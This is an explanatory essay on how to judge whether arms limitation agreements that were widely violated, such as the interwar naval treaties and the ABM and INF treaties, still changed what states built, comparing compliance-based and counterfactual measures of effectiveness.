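# Judging whether widely violated arms limitation agreements still changed outcomes

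## What does it mean for an arms agreement to be broken, and to work?

In February 1922 the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States signed a treaty in Washington that limited their navies. It mainly limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the heaviest and most expensive warships of the time. The tables in HM Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) list 45 completed capital ships for scrapping (15 American, 20 British and 10 Japanese) and 50 that the same three navies could keep for the time being. But states also cheated on the naval limits of the period. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes the cheating as extensive and Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst violations of the tonnage limit. This makes it hard to use the naval treaties as evidence that arms agreements simply work or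 simply fail.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. Arms limitation in the narrow sense leaves a weapon legal but caps its number, size or power. In a looser sense, it also includes outright bans. Compliance is how closely a party's conduct matches what the agreement requires. A breach, or violation, is conduct forbidden by an agreement that is in force and binds the party. Effectiveness is how far the agreement changed conduct or results from what they would have been without it.

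Whether a state complied with an arms agreement is a separate question from whether the agreement changed what it built. Suppose a state wants forty submarines, promises to stop at ten and secretly builds fifteen. It has broken its promise, but it still has twenty-five fewer submarines than it wanted. A state can also keep a promise without giving anything up. In 1935 Germany agreed to hold its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Germany had so few ships that, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), it would have needed many years to exceed that limit even without a treaty.

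### The agreements

Most of the evidence comes from three groups of agreements. The oldest is the series of naval treaties that began with the Washington treaty of 1922. That treaty eventually allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. These are tons of standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. At London in 1930, the same five powers agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted caps on smaller warships. For cruisers, the figures in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* add up to 339,000 tons for Britain, 323,500 for the United States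 and 208,850 for Japan. The Anglo-German agreement followed in 1935. A second London treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936, dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. Britain denounced what was left of the system in September 1939.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were among its first parties, and most states have since joined.

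The missile treaties were agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither side could shield its whole territory. The United States withdrew from it in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished the two sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left it in 2019, after accusing Russia of fielding a forbidden missile.

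Limits on artificial intelligence are newer and looser. Lamberth and Scharre think that a total ban on military AI is unworkable because the technology is so general and widespread, but that states could still prohibit some uses if it were clear which uses were banned and states could check one another's compliance.

### Three levels of effect

An arms agreement can change what states build, test and deploy. Those changes can in turn affect the military balance between states and the cost of maintaining it. The final outcome is whether a war or some other catastrophe happens. Researchers who study environmental treaties distinguish similar levels. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness*, a comparison of the ozone and climate regimes, scores each on "output", "outcome" and "impact". The political scientist Arild Underdal argued in 1992 that anyone judging such a regime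 has to decide exactly what they are evaluating before choosing a standard.

The assessment of the Washington treaty depends on the level considered. At the level of conduct, the reported cuts were large. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. These figures seem to include ships still under construction.

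The treaty had mixed results. Krepon quotes the diplomatic historian Arthur Tiedemann, who thought it had secured the home territories of both Japan and the United States. Japan had too few capital ships to invade the eastern Pacific, and the American navy would struggle to operate near Japan because the signatories had also promised not to build new fortifications or bases on many Pacific islands. Tiedemann thought this gave Japan control of East Asian waters. The treaty also brought only partial savings, because the rivalry moved to heavy cruisers and submarines.

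The Second World War came despite the naval treaties. One analyst compared naval limitation to Prohibition, a "noble experiment" that failed. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency accepted that the treaties had not prevented the war but rejected the inference that they had been worthless. Much of this dispute is about causes. Critics blamed the treaties for the weakness of the American navy before the war. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, answered that Congress and the President had held back construction, with public support. In his favour, American building plans in 1936 did not aim to reach even the permitted strength until 1942. A critic could reply that the treaties had helped create the public mood that kept budgets low.

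Breaches can have political effects even when they have little military effect. Germany evaded the military clauses of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles throughout the 1920s. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that, as late as 1930, these evasions had barely affected the former Allies' security. But they convinced French officials that Germany could not be trusted, which made France less willing to revise the treaty and worsened relations further.

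### Breaches, loopholes and exits

Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies the subject, a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. Breaches of arms agreements mostly take one of these forms:

- **Exceeding a numerical limit.** Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were heavier than the naval treaties allowed.
- **Running a secret forbidden programme.** Germany built and tested arms in the Soviet Union in the 1920s and early 1930s, against the terms of Versailles.
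- **Building a forbidden facility.** The Soviet Union put up a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which its own foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later called "an open violation" of the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

A state that uses a loophole does only what the text allows, even if the result defeats the agreement's purpose. Before the First World War, the powers had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre consider technically allowable. The Washington treaty likewise set no total for cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so the navies that turned to building them broke no rule. Shifting effort from a limited weapon to one the agreement doesn't limit is called substitution, and it can make an agreement ineffective even though every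 party complies. Some treaties also let parties exceed the limits under certain conditions. The escalator clauses in the 1936 London treaty allowed this if a state outside the treaty exceeded them first (Naval Gazing, 2019).

Withdrawal can also be lawful. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. The Washington treaty ran to the end of 1936, and any party could end it then by giving two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934. Japan broke no agreement when it began building the battleship Yamato in 1937, at nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons.

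Critics of arms control tend to blur these distinctions. An essay from the Hoover Institution begins, "The history of arms control agreements is the history of violations", and later names states that "bent or broke" the London naval limits, as if bending and breaking were one offence. Its account of North Korea does separate the steps. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, international inspectors charged it with a violation in 1993, and it withdrew in 2003. The critics still have a point, because a state that withdraws as soon as a limit begins to hurt may leave its neighbours no safer than a state that cheats. A lawful exit does give the neighbours warning. In Japan's case they had two years, though Krepon notes that the United States still reacted sluggishly.

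A breach by one party can also allow another to leave the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, the breach must be "material", which the text reproduced by AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization) defines as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In 1988 the United States considered declaring the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a material breach of the ABM Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, that declaration would have laid the legal groundwork for the United States to abandon the treaty.

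### What "widely violated" can mean

"Widely violated" can mean that many parties cheated, that one party cheated on a large scale, or that there were many small breaches. Suppose five navies each build ten cruisers that are 500 tons over a 10,000-ton limit. There are five violators, fifty breaches and 25,000 forbidden tons, but the excess is spread evenly, so no navy gains on another. Now suppose four navies comply and the fifth secretly builds one 35,000-ton battleship beyond its allowance. Counting violators or breaches would make the first case look far worse, but an admiral would worry much more about the second.

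The number of parties also matters, because one violator is a tiny fraction of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members but was half of the ABM Treaty's. A single act can also be a serious breach. The U.S. government (1988), for example, described the one radar at Krasnoyarsk as a significant violation of a central element of the ABM Treaty.

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes minor or "technical" non-compliance from substantial non-compliance, and deliberate breaches from unintentional ones. Some breaches come from honest disagreement about what the agreement requires. A count of breaches therefore measures very little if it treats a late declaration the same as a hidden weapons plant.

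### How anyone knows

Verification means monitoring the parties with satellites, sensors or inspectors and judging from the evidence whether they comply. According to UNIDIR, its purpose is to detect breaches, deter them, and let compliant parties prove their compliance. Verification can deter breaches even when detection is uncertain, because a party considering cheating cannot be sure of staying hidden. But detection must come early enough for the other parties to respond. Verification does not legally bind states outside the treaty, and it cannot replace enforcement.

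Governments can agree that something exists and still dispute whether it violates a treaty. The Krasnoyarsk radar was enormous and nobody denied that it existed, but they disputed its purpose, which Soviet officials said was to track objects in space. An internal Soviet note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, conceded that the antenna faced a direction the treaty did not allow.

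States also dislike being monitored. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it exposes the monitored state to attack. Negotiators can sometimes find a technical solution. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to identify the type of missile inside, but the machine's resolution was set too low to show sensitive design details.

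The agreements differ considerably in how much checking they provide for. The INF Treaty had on-site inspectors. Under the ABM Treaty, each side relied on its own intelligence, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The Washington treaty required its members to tell each other the dimensions and displacement of new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but gave nobody the right to measure the ships. Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, gathered what information they could.

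A record of violations may partly reflect how closely compliance was inspected. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that the interwar agreements with the most elaborate supervision had the most detected violations. Versailles, with its Allied control commissions, had the most, while the naval treaties "appear to have been honored by their signatories". The agency attributed the difference to consent, since the victors had imposed Versailles and the naval powers had negotiated their limits freely. That may be right, but inspection also exposes violations, and the overweight cruisers suggest that the naval record looked clean partly because nobody weighed the ships. A lack of inspection can also allow unfounded suspicions to persist. American officers suspected Japan for years of secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, which no foreign naval observer could visit, but the agency's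 researchers found nothing in the Japanese records to support the suspicion.

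## Should success be measured against full compliance or against no agreement?

Since the early 1990s, political scientists and international lawyers have argued over how much the number of states that obey a treaty tells us about it. Most of their evidence comes from environmental and trade agreements, but the same argument applies to arms agreements. Any breach counts against a treaty if the standard is full compliance, but it is only part of the evidence if the standard is what would have happened without the treaty.

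### Good compliance and shallow promises

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed that states tend to keep their agreements. They thought that nobody could verify the general level of compliance, but they found this a more useful working assumption than its rival, that states cheat when it pays. In their view, lapses often come from vague treaty language, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or changes that no government controls. They therefore recommended mild remedies: better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They thought punishment could set off a long exchange of retaliation over a minor offence.

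Even Chayes and Chayes did not use full compliance as their standard. They thought it enough for overall compliance to stay at a level that is "acceptable" given the interests the treaty protects. They also knew that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, they noted, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. They still considered compliance a fair first approximation of effectiveness, since governments usually write treaties to require conduct they expect to help.

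Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, used a story about school orchestras to criticise measuring a treaty's effect by compliance. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm. She hears equally few mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and in a district that has cut none, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that they promised little. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because states tend to join agreements that require what they already meant to do.

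Downs and colleagues therefore looked at the "depth" of a treaty, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They used a simple model of two countries to show why depth makes cheating more tempting. Without a treaty, each country would charge tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if a cheat can expect two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even if retaliation lasted for ever, the two countries could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's inputs, but the pattern is plausible for arms too, because a state may gain much more from breaking a limit that holds it far below its plans than from breaking one that barely constrains it.

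Downs and colleagues judged most American arms control agreements signed since 1945 to be shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles. But the United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. The agreement also let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. The follow-up treaty, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed a 40 per cent increase in land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both governments could comply fully with such limits and still carry out most of their plans. This is strong evidence against measuring success by compliance, but it doesn't quite prove that SALT changed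 nothing, because the governments might have planned larger forces if the talks had failed.

Downs and colleagues thought that the INF Treaty and the agreements on conventional forces in Europe and on strategic arms reduction (START) went deeper. START, for example, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. But they hesitated over how much credit these treaties deserved, because estimating what Moscow would have done without them would normally mean projecting earlier Soviet behaviour forward, and the political system that produced that behaviour no longer existed. They compared relying on such a projection to crediting NATO with the difference between Germany's conduct during the Second World War and its conduct afterwards.

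The Washington naval treaty was the main exception for Downs and colleagues. They reported that arms control scholars agreed it was the most ambitious arms agreement ever drawn up and also the one with the most compliance problems. They blamed deliberate exploitation for much of the noncompliance, since vague wording could not explain seriously overweight ships. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, they listed the battleship Yamato, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but Japan had lawfully left the treaty before building it. Still, if states cheat most on the treaties that demand most, a long list of violations may be a sign of an ambitious agreement. Downs and colleagues did not make this claim. They measured a treaty's depth by what it required, and acknowledged that what it achieved could be quite different.

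### Low compliance with a real effect

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, treats compliance and effectiveness as entirely separate, because a state's conduct can match a rule for unrelated reasons. After the Soviet collapse, factories closed across the region and pollution fell, so the successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties that had no influence on them. Raustiala makes a similar point about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which for many members only forbids weapons they were not trying to build.

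The whaling quotas are the standard example of high compliance with little effect, but Raustiala notes evidence that the Soviet Union falsified its catch figures and may have far exceeded its quotas. Some of the apparent compliance may therefore not have been real, and a clean record on an arms agreement could be misleading in the same way.

His examples of the opposite case come from American domestic law. Most motorists break the speed limit, but they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a rule requiring a "reasonable" speed, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the opening months. Most of the fastest drivers came from other states, some perhaps attracted by the new rule, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the limit very well. Los Angeles has violated federal air quality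 standards for decades, but its ozone pollution has fallen. In the late 1980s it could exceed the limit on 180 days a year, and the estimate for 1999 was fewer than 60. Raustiala accepts that other factors may have contributed, but he thinks few people would say the law had no effect. He also accepts that, other things being equal, more compliance with a well-designed rule is better.

An American majority can impose a strict standard on an unwilling city, whereas states must consent to a treaty and tend to keep its demands easy to meet. Widespread failure to meet a demanding standard is therefore less common among treaties, but it can still happen if governments misjudge their future interests or sign in bad faith.

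The political scientist Lisa Martin went further in *Against Compliance* (2012), arguing that researchers studying the effects of international law should stop using compliance as their measure and instead compare the policies states carry out with what those states would have done otherwise. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, also distinguishes compliance from effectiveness and points out that each can be high or low regardless of the other.

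Meyer gives two reasons why a focus on compliance may understate the effect of international law. International rules are often vague, and states keep negotiating their meaning after signing. A state that appears to breach an agreement may still accept it and be seeking a favourable interpretation. Governments may also join a treaty knowing that they will fall short of it, because they want foreign help or outside pressure on their successors. A new democracy might sign a human rights treaty hoping to restrain a less liberal government later. That government may break the treaty and still behave better than it would have without one.

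These mechanisms fit arms agreements less well. Meyer takes most of his examples from human rights and the environment, where a government that falls short can often admit it and ask for help. A state that builds a secret weapons plant is not openly proposing a new reading of the treaty, and outside pressure cannot improve its behaviour until somebody finds the plant. It is still a mistake, however, to take individual breaches as proof that international law is ineffective in general, just as a single burglary does not prove that laws against theft have no effect. Meyer calls this mistake the "Perfect Compliance Fallacy", a term he takes from the law professor Peter Spiro.

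### Putting a number on effectiveness

Someone who accepts that a violated treaty can work still needs a way to say how well it worked. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), proposed a score for "regimes", the political scientists' word for a treaty together with the institutions and habits around it:

**E = (actual − no-agreement) / (optimum − no-agreement)**

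"Actual" is what happened, such as the percentage by which states cut a pollutant. "No-agreement" is the estimated result if the regime had never existed. "Optimum" is the result a perfect regime would have achieved. The bottom of the fraction is the total possible improvement, and the top is the improvement the regime produced. A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything a perfect regime could have.

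The optimum need not be the legal limit. Governments negotiate the limit themselves, and if they set it at a level they would have reached anyway, measuring against it would let them score well for an unambitious target. Helm and Sprinz found almost exactly this in a European treaty on sulphur pollution, which causes acid rain. The treaty told its members to cut emissions by at least 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. According to the experts they consulted, the 25 countries in the study would together have cut emissions by 41 per cent without any regime. The actual cut was 49 per cent, and the calculated optimum was 62 per cent. This gave a score of 0.39 (0.38 using the rounded figures), which means that although the countries as a group far exceeded the legal target, they made well under half of the extra cuts that a perfect regime would have produced.

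That score depended heavily on how quickly Helm and Sprinz assumed environmental damage rises with pollution, which they needed to know to find the optimum. They preferred to assume that the damage accelerates. When they assumed instead that it rises in a straight line, the optimum moved to 76 per cent and the score fell to 0.24, although the emissions were the same.

In *Inferences and Indices* (2001), Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental regimes, reviewed attempts to build an index of effectiveness and called the results modest, "though hardly trivial". He saw deep problems with both of the estimated terms. Helm and Sprinz had treated the no-agreement level as a Nash equilibrium, in which no state can do better by changing its own policy alone. Many situations have several such equilibria, and theory often doesn't determine which one would occur. Young also argued that this approach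 overstates a regime's effect by assuming that states wouldn't cooperate at all without it. The approach also leaves out population, technology and economic growth, which affect results however governments bargain.

He considered the optimum essentially contested, because people disagree about which costs and benefits to count. A regime might do well on its main target while its side effects did more harm than good. Governments might also learn things about the problem from the regime that the emissions figures don't show.

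Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), accepted much of this criticism, agreeing that there can be several equilibria and that no model includes every relevant factor. They pointed out, however, that the experts behind the sulphur estimates knew how much cooperation existed before the regime, so the estimates did not assume that there was none. They also argued that if an analyst overestimates the no-agreement level by a similar amount before and after a change of rules, the scores may still show correctly whether the change helped. More broadly, they argued that nobody can attribute an effect to a treaty without some idea of what would have happened otherwise, and that Young had offered no better way to form one.

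In *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Young doubted that a faulty measure is better than none, and thought the revised method still had problems with both the no-agreement level and the optimum. The three defenders replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) that the score was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. The two sides disagreed more about measurement than about whether regimes have effects. Young and Underdal later worked together on a statistical comparison of environmental regimes, and Breitmeier, Underdal and Young concluded in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* that regimes do make a difference.

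Young's objection to the optimum is even more serious for arms than for acid rain. Most people would agree that less sulphur is better, at least until removing it costs too much, but there is less agreement about nuclear weapons. As *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out, some advocates of arms control want to abolish nuclear weapons and others want stable deterrence between the states that have them. An abolitionist's optimum is zero warheads, while someone who relies on deterrence might want several hundred on each side and might think that fewer would make war more likely. The two could agree on every fact about a treaty and still give it different scores. It is therefore safer to report the estimated number of weapons avoided first, and to add a score only with its optimum stated.

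### A worked example

Suppose that two rival states agree to hold no more than 100 missiles between them, and that they would have built 200 without the agreement. They cheat and end up with 130. That is 30 per cent more than full compliance would have allowed, but 70 fewer missiles than there would have been with no agreement. If the optimum is the same as the limit, the score is (130 − 200) / (100 − 200), or 0.7.

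Suppose another pair of rivals signs the same treaty and builds exactly 100 missiles, as many as they ever wanted. They comply perfectly but give up nothing. If the optimum is also 100, the formula cannot produce a score for them because the denominator is zero. If the optimum is 50, they score 0, while the cheating pair scores 0.47.

Austria was a real case of this kind in the sulphur study. The experts thought it would have cut emissions by 80 per cent without the regime, which was also its calculated optimum. It cut them by 82 per cent, and Helm and Sprinz gave it the top score, with an asterisk to show that it had exceeded the optimum. A reader who missed the asterisk might credit the regime with the whole cut, almost all of which Austria would have made anyway.

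All of this depends on the no-agreement level, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. The table varies that estimate and keeps the limit at 100 and the actual number at 130.

| Estimated missiles without the agreement | Missiles avoided | Score if the optimum is 100 | Score if the optimum is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −20 | −2.00 | −0.33 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
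| 200 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 170 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The breach is the same size in every row, but the verdict ranges from harmful to very good. Changing the estimate of the no-agreement level affects the score most when that estimate is close to the actual number. With an optimum of 100, raising the estimate from 150 to 200 increases the score from 0.40 to 0.70, while raising it from 250 to 300 increases the score only from 0.80 to 0.85. A rough estimate may therefore be enough if an agreement held states far below their plans, but if the effect was small, even a careful estimate may not show whether the agreement helped.

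The negative scores in the top row lie outside the range that Helm and Sprinz allowed for. They could mean that the estimate was too low or that the treaty backfired, perhaps because both governments treated the ceiling as a target and built more than they would have without it. A treaty's effect can also change over time. The pair that wanted only 100 missiles might want 300 ten years later, and a treaty that previously had no effect would then begin to restrain them. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, extended the score to account for effects over time.

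### The case for full compliance

The table also shows why many officials and lawyers prefer to judge an agreement by its written limits, which are much harder to manipulate after the fact. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh ships, at least when they have access, but nobody can inspect the missiles a state would have built without the agreement. A government caught with its share of the 130 missiles can therefore claim that the two sides would otherwise have built 400, which gives the treaty a score of 0.9. Governments that expect to be judged this way would also have a reason to announce inflated plans before negotiations start.

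Putnam (2019) makes a related case for keeping the concept of compliance in academic research. She argues that dropping it because of its problems is an overcorrection that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. This seems right for arms agreements, because we can't tell whether a limit held a navy back without knowing how close the navy came to it.

Full compliance also matters to the states that keep their word. The total of 130 missiles could mean 65 on each side, or 50 on one and 80 on the other. The score is 0.7 either way, but in the second case one state has kept to its half of the limit and faces a rival with 30 more missiles, which may be worse for it than having no treaty. Cheating can also spread. Downs and colleagues describe fishing agreements under which governments saw little reason to make their own fleets obey rules that other fleets would probably ignore.

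The remaining argument concerns trust in law. Benedict Kingsbury's *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions* describes and challenges the common view that a legal system needs a reasonable match between its rules and actual behaviour, so that widespread disobedience calls the existence of the law into question. Roberts (2001) raised a more practical worry, warning that unresolved compliance problems threatened the future of the whole arms control regime. If he was right, breaching one treaty can do damage that no estimate of that treaty's own effects would include.

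There are good reasons to hold states to their promises, but full compliance is a poor test of whether an agreement was worth having. Negotiators who are judged by later compliance can guarantee a perfect result by asking for nothing difficult. Governments do need to know whether the parties kept their promises when they decide whether to protest, retaliate or trust the same partner again. But when they decide whether to sign, keep or replace a treaty, they need to know whether it changes anything, and that requires a comparison with having no agreement. In 1988 American officials faced both kinds of decision over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. They had to compare the radar with the text of the ABM Treaty to decide whether it was a breach. Before deciding whether to abandon the treaty over it, they also had to judge what the Soviet Union would build without the treaty.

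## How can anyone estimate what would have happened without an agreement?

An estimate of the fleet that Japan would have built without the Washington limits is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if the past had gone differently. The political scientist Jack Levy points out that leaders use such claims to defend their policies, by stressing the disasters that other choices would have caused. A government that wants to leave a treaty has a motive to insist that nothing would change without it, so an outside judge needs evidence that doesn't depend on any government's word.

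### Testing a claim about something that never happened

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that when experiments are impossible, there are only two ways to support a claim that one thing caused another. An analyst can look at similar real cases, some without the supposed cause, and see whether the effect is missing from those too. Or the analyst can imagine the same case without the cause and argue about what would have followed. With only a single case, the analyst cannot separate one cause from everything else that was happening. In statistical terms, the problem is a lack of degrees of freedom, which are the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one. One treaty with one possible cause gives minus one, so the analyst has to add a case, real or imagined.

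A claim about what would have happened without an agreement is more than a guess if it rests on independent evidence, which critics can check. Fearon names two kinds: general principles that have support apart from the claim being tested, and historical facts about the situation. Suppose someone says that Britain would have built four more battleships without a treaty. They might cite the principle that governments tend to build warships when a rival does, and the facts that the shipyards had spare capacity and Parliament had voted the money.

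The imagined change must also be compatible with the facts that are held fixed. Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls this condition "cotenability". In his example, Stephen Van Evera had argued that European leaders' faith in striking first was an important cause of the First World War, because leaders who trusted in defence would have had less reason to rush their armies to the front. Scott Sagan replied that states with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to other wars. If Sagan was right, Van Evera could not remove the faith in striking first and keep the rest of 1914 as it was. The Washington treaty raises the same problem. Its tonnage limits were part of the same bargain as the promise not to fortify many Pacific islands, so a world without the limits but with the promise may not make sense.

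For this reason Fearon expected counterfactuals to work best for small causes, such as a specific policy decision, where records often show that leaders considered several options. It is easier to say what Congress would have paid for in 1923 if the Senate had rejected the Washington treaty than to describe the 1930s without any arms control. Ranking causes is harder still, because to show that a treaty did more than tight budgets to limit a navy, an analyst would have to imagine both the treaty with generous budgets and tight budgets with no treaty.

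In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed a checklist for judging counterfactuals. A counterfactual should state clearly what changes and what results, rewrite as little known history as possible, and agree with well-established theories and statistical patterns. It should also imply something that researchers could look for in the real world. If a treaty held back a navy's submarine programme, for example, the navy's files might contain submarine designs shelved after the signing. Few claims about a major treaty will pass every test, since removing the treaty is already a large change to history. But the checklist helps to identify claims that can be tested against evidence.

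### Plans, archives and the weapons left free

A building plan from before the agreement is the most direct evidence of what a state meant to do. The analyst finds the last plan that the negotiations had not yet influenced and checks how much of it the legislature had funded. The analyst then multiplies the unfunded part by the share of its plans that the state usually completed. The estimated effect is the difference between the adjusted total and what the state built. If a navy planned 20 unfunded cruisers, normally completed 60 per cent of such plans and built 8 under a treaty, it would have built about 12 without the treaty, so the treaty prevented about 4. Subtracting the 8 from the original 20 would have given an effect of 12. This method suits the warship programmes that the naval powers cancelled after 1922.

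The main weakness of estimating from earlier building plans is that plans are only partly forecasts. Admirals ask for more than they expect to get, and a government heading for a conference may announce ships mainly to trade them away. Plans also go out of date. A programme from 1921 does not allow for the Depression or for what rivals would have built in response, so it is a much better guide to 1925 than to 1935.

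Archives can show whether an agreement changed a particular decision. In a method called process tracing, researchers choose a decision, such as whether to start work on a new missile, establish which options the leaders were considering, and follow the discussion to see whether the treaty affected the choice. They should look just as hard for evidence against the treaty's influence, such as a finance ministry that had already refused to fund the missile. This method fits Fearon's advice well because the officials themselves describe the alternatives.

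The records can still mislead. Officials often have several motives and write down the respectable one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses the Nixon administration's negotiation of the ABM Treaty to show how one agreement could combine the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. A researcher who found only the memos about stability would misjudge what the administration might have done without the treaty. A successful treaty may also leave little trace in the records, because officials stop proposing weapons they know it forbids. The biggest weakness is access, because democracies usually open more of their files than dictatorships do, which often leaves the thinnest evidence for the states with the most to hide.

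Another approach compares the weapons an agreement limited with similar weapons it did not. The analyst measures how each category changed in the same states over the same years, and treats the difference between the two changes as the effect of the limit. Economists call this "difference-in-differences". It helps separate the effect of the limit from that of a recession or a change of government, which should affect both categories.

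Substitution can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a state has 100 submarines and 100 cruisers, and a treaty limits only submarines. Ten years later it has 80 submarines and 130 cruisers. If we assume that submarines would have grown as much as cruisers did, the treaty prevented 50 submarines. But suppose the state would have had 115 of each without the treaty, and built the extra 15 cruisers with money it could no longer spend on submarines. Then the treaty prevented only 35 submarines, and the combined total was only 20 lower than it would have been. The shift in spending offset part of the treaty's benefit and also made the limit look more effective than it was.

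States may also agree to limit a weapon because they have lost interest in it. Scharre and Lamberth observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that many successful agreements cover weapons that are not particularly effective. States might have cut back on these weapons anyway while continuing to build up more useful ones, and anyone comparing the two would then wrongly attribute the difference to the agreement.

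### Comparing members with non-members

Some treaties have enough members and non-members for a statistical comparison. The main obstacle is the selection effect. In von Stein's terms, a treaty may constrain its members, by changing their behaviour, or merely screen them, by attracting states that would have behaved that way anyway. Medical researchers avoid this problem by deciding at random which patients receive a drug, but, as she pointed out in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), nobody can assign states to treaties at random.

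Von Stein tested this on a financial rule, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of observations (350 of 1,354), and non-signatories in 76 per cent (1,326 of 1,746). At face value, signing reduced the rate of restriction by 50 percentage points.

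But the Fund usually encouraged countries to sign after they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein found that among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. Once she controlled for other measured differences, these countries' behaviour in those four years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed.

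An earlier study by Beth Simmons had controlled for many measured differences between the countries and put the effect of signing at up to 27 points. Von Stein thought this left out things nobody could measure, such as how strongly a government believed in open markets. She used two linked equations, one to predict which countries would sign and the other to predict which would restrict payments. If countries that were more likely to sign than the first equation predicted were also less likely to restrict payments than the second predicted, she inferred a hidden cause behind both and adjusted for it. The estimate fell to about 13 points, and she concluded that the legal commitment had little constraining power of its own.

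Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that worries about breaking its word will sign only if it expects to comply, and will then try harder to comply when conditions get difficult. They also thought that the treaty might cause some of the change seen before signing, since a cautious government would bring its policies into line first. Likewise, if a government cuts its naval programme because it expects to sign an arms agreement, an analyst who uses the reduced programme as the no-agreement baseline will miss part of the agreement's effect.

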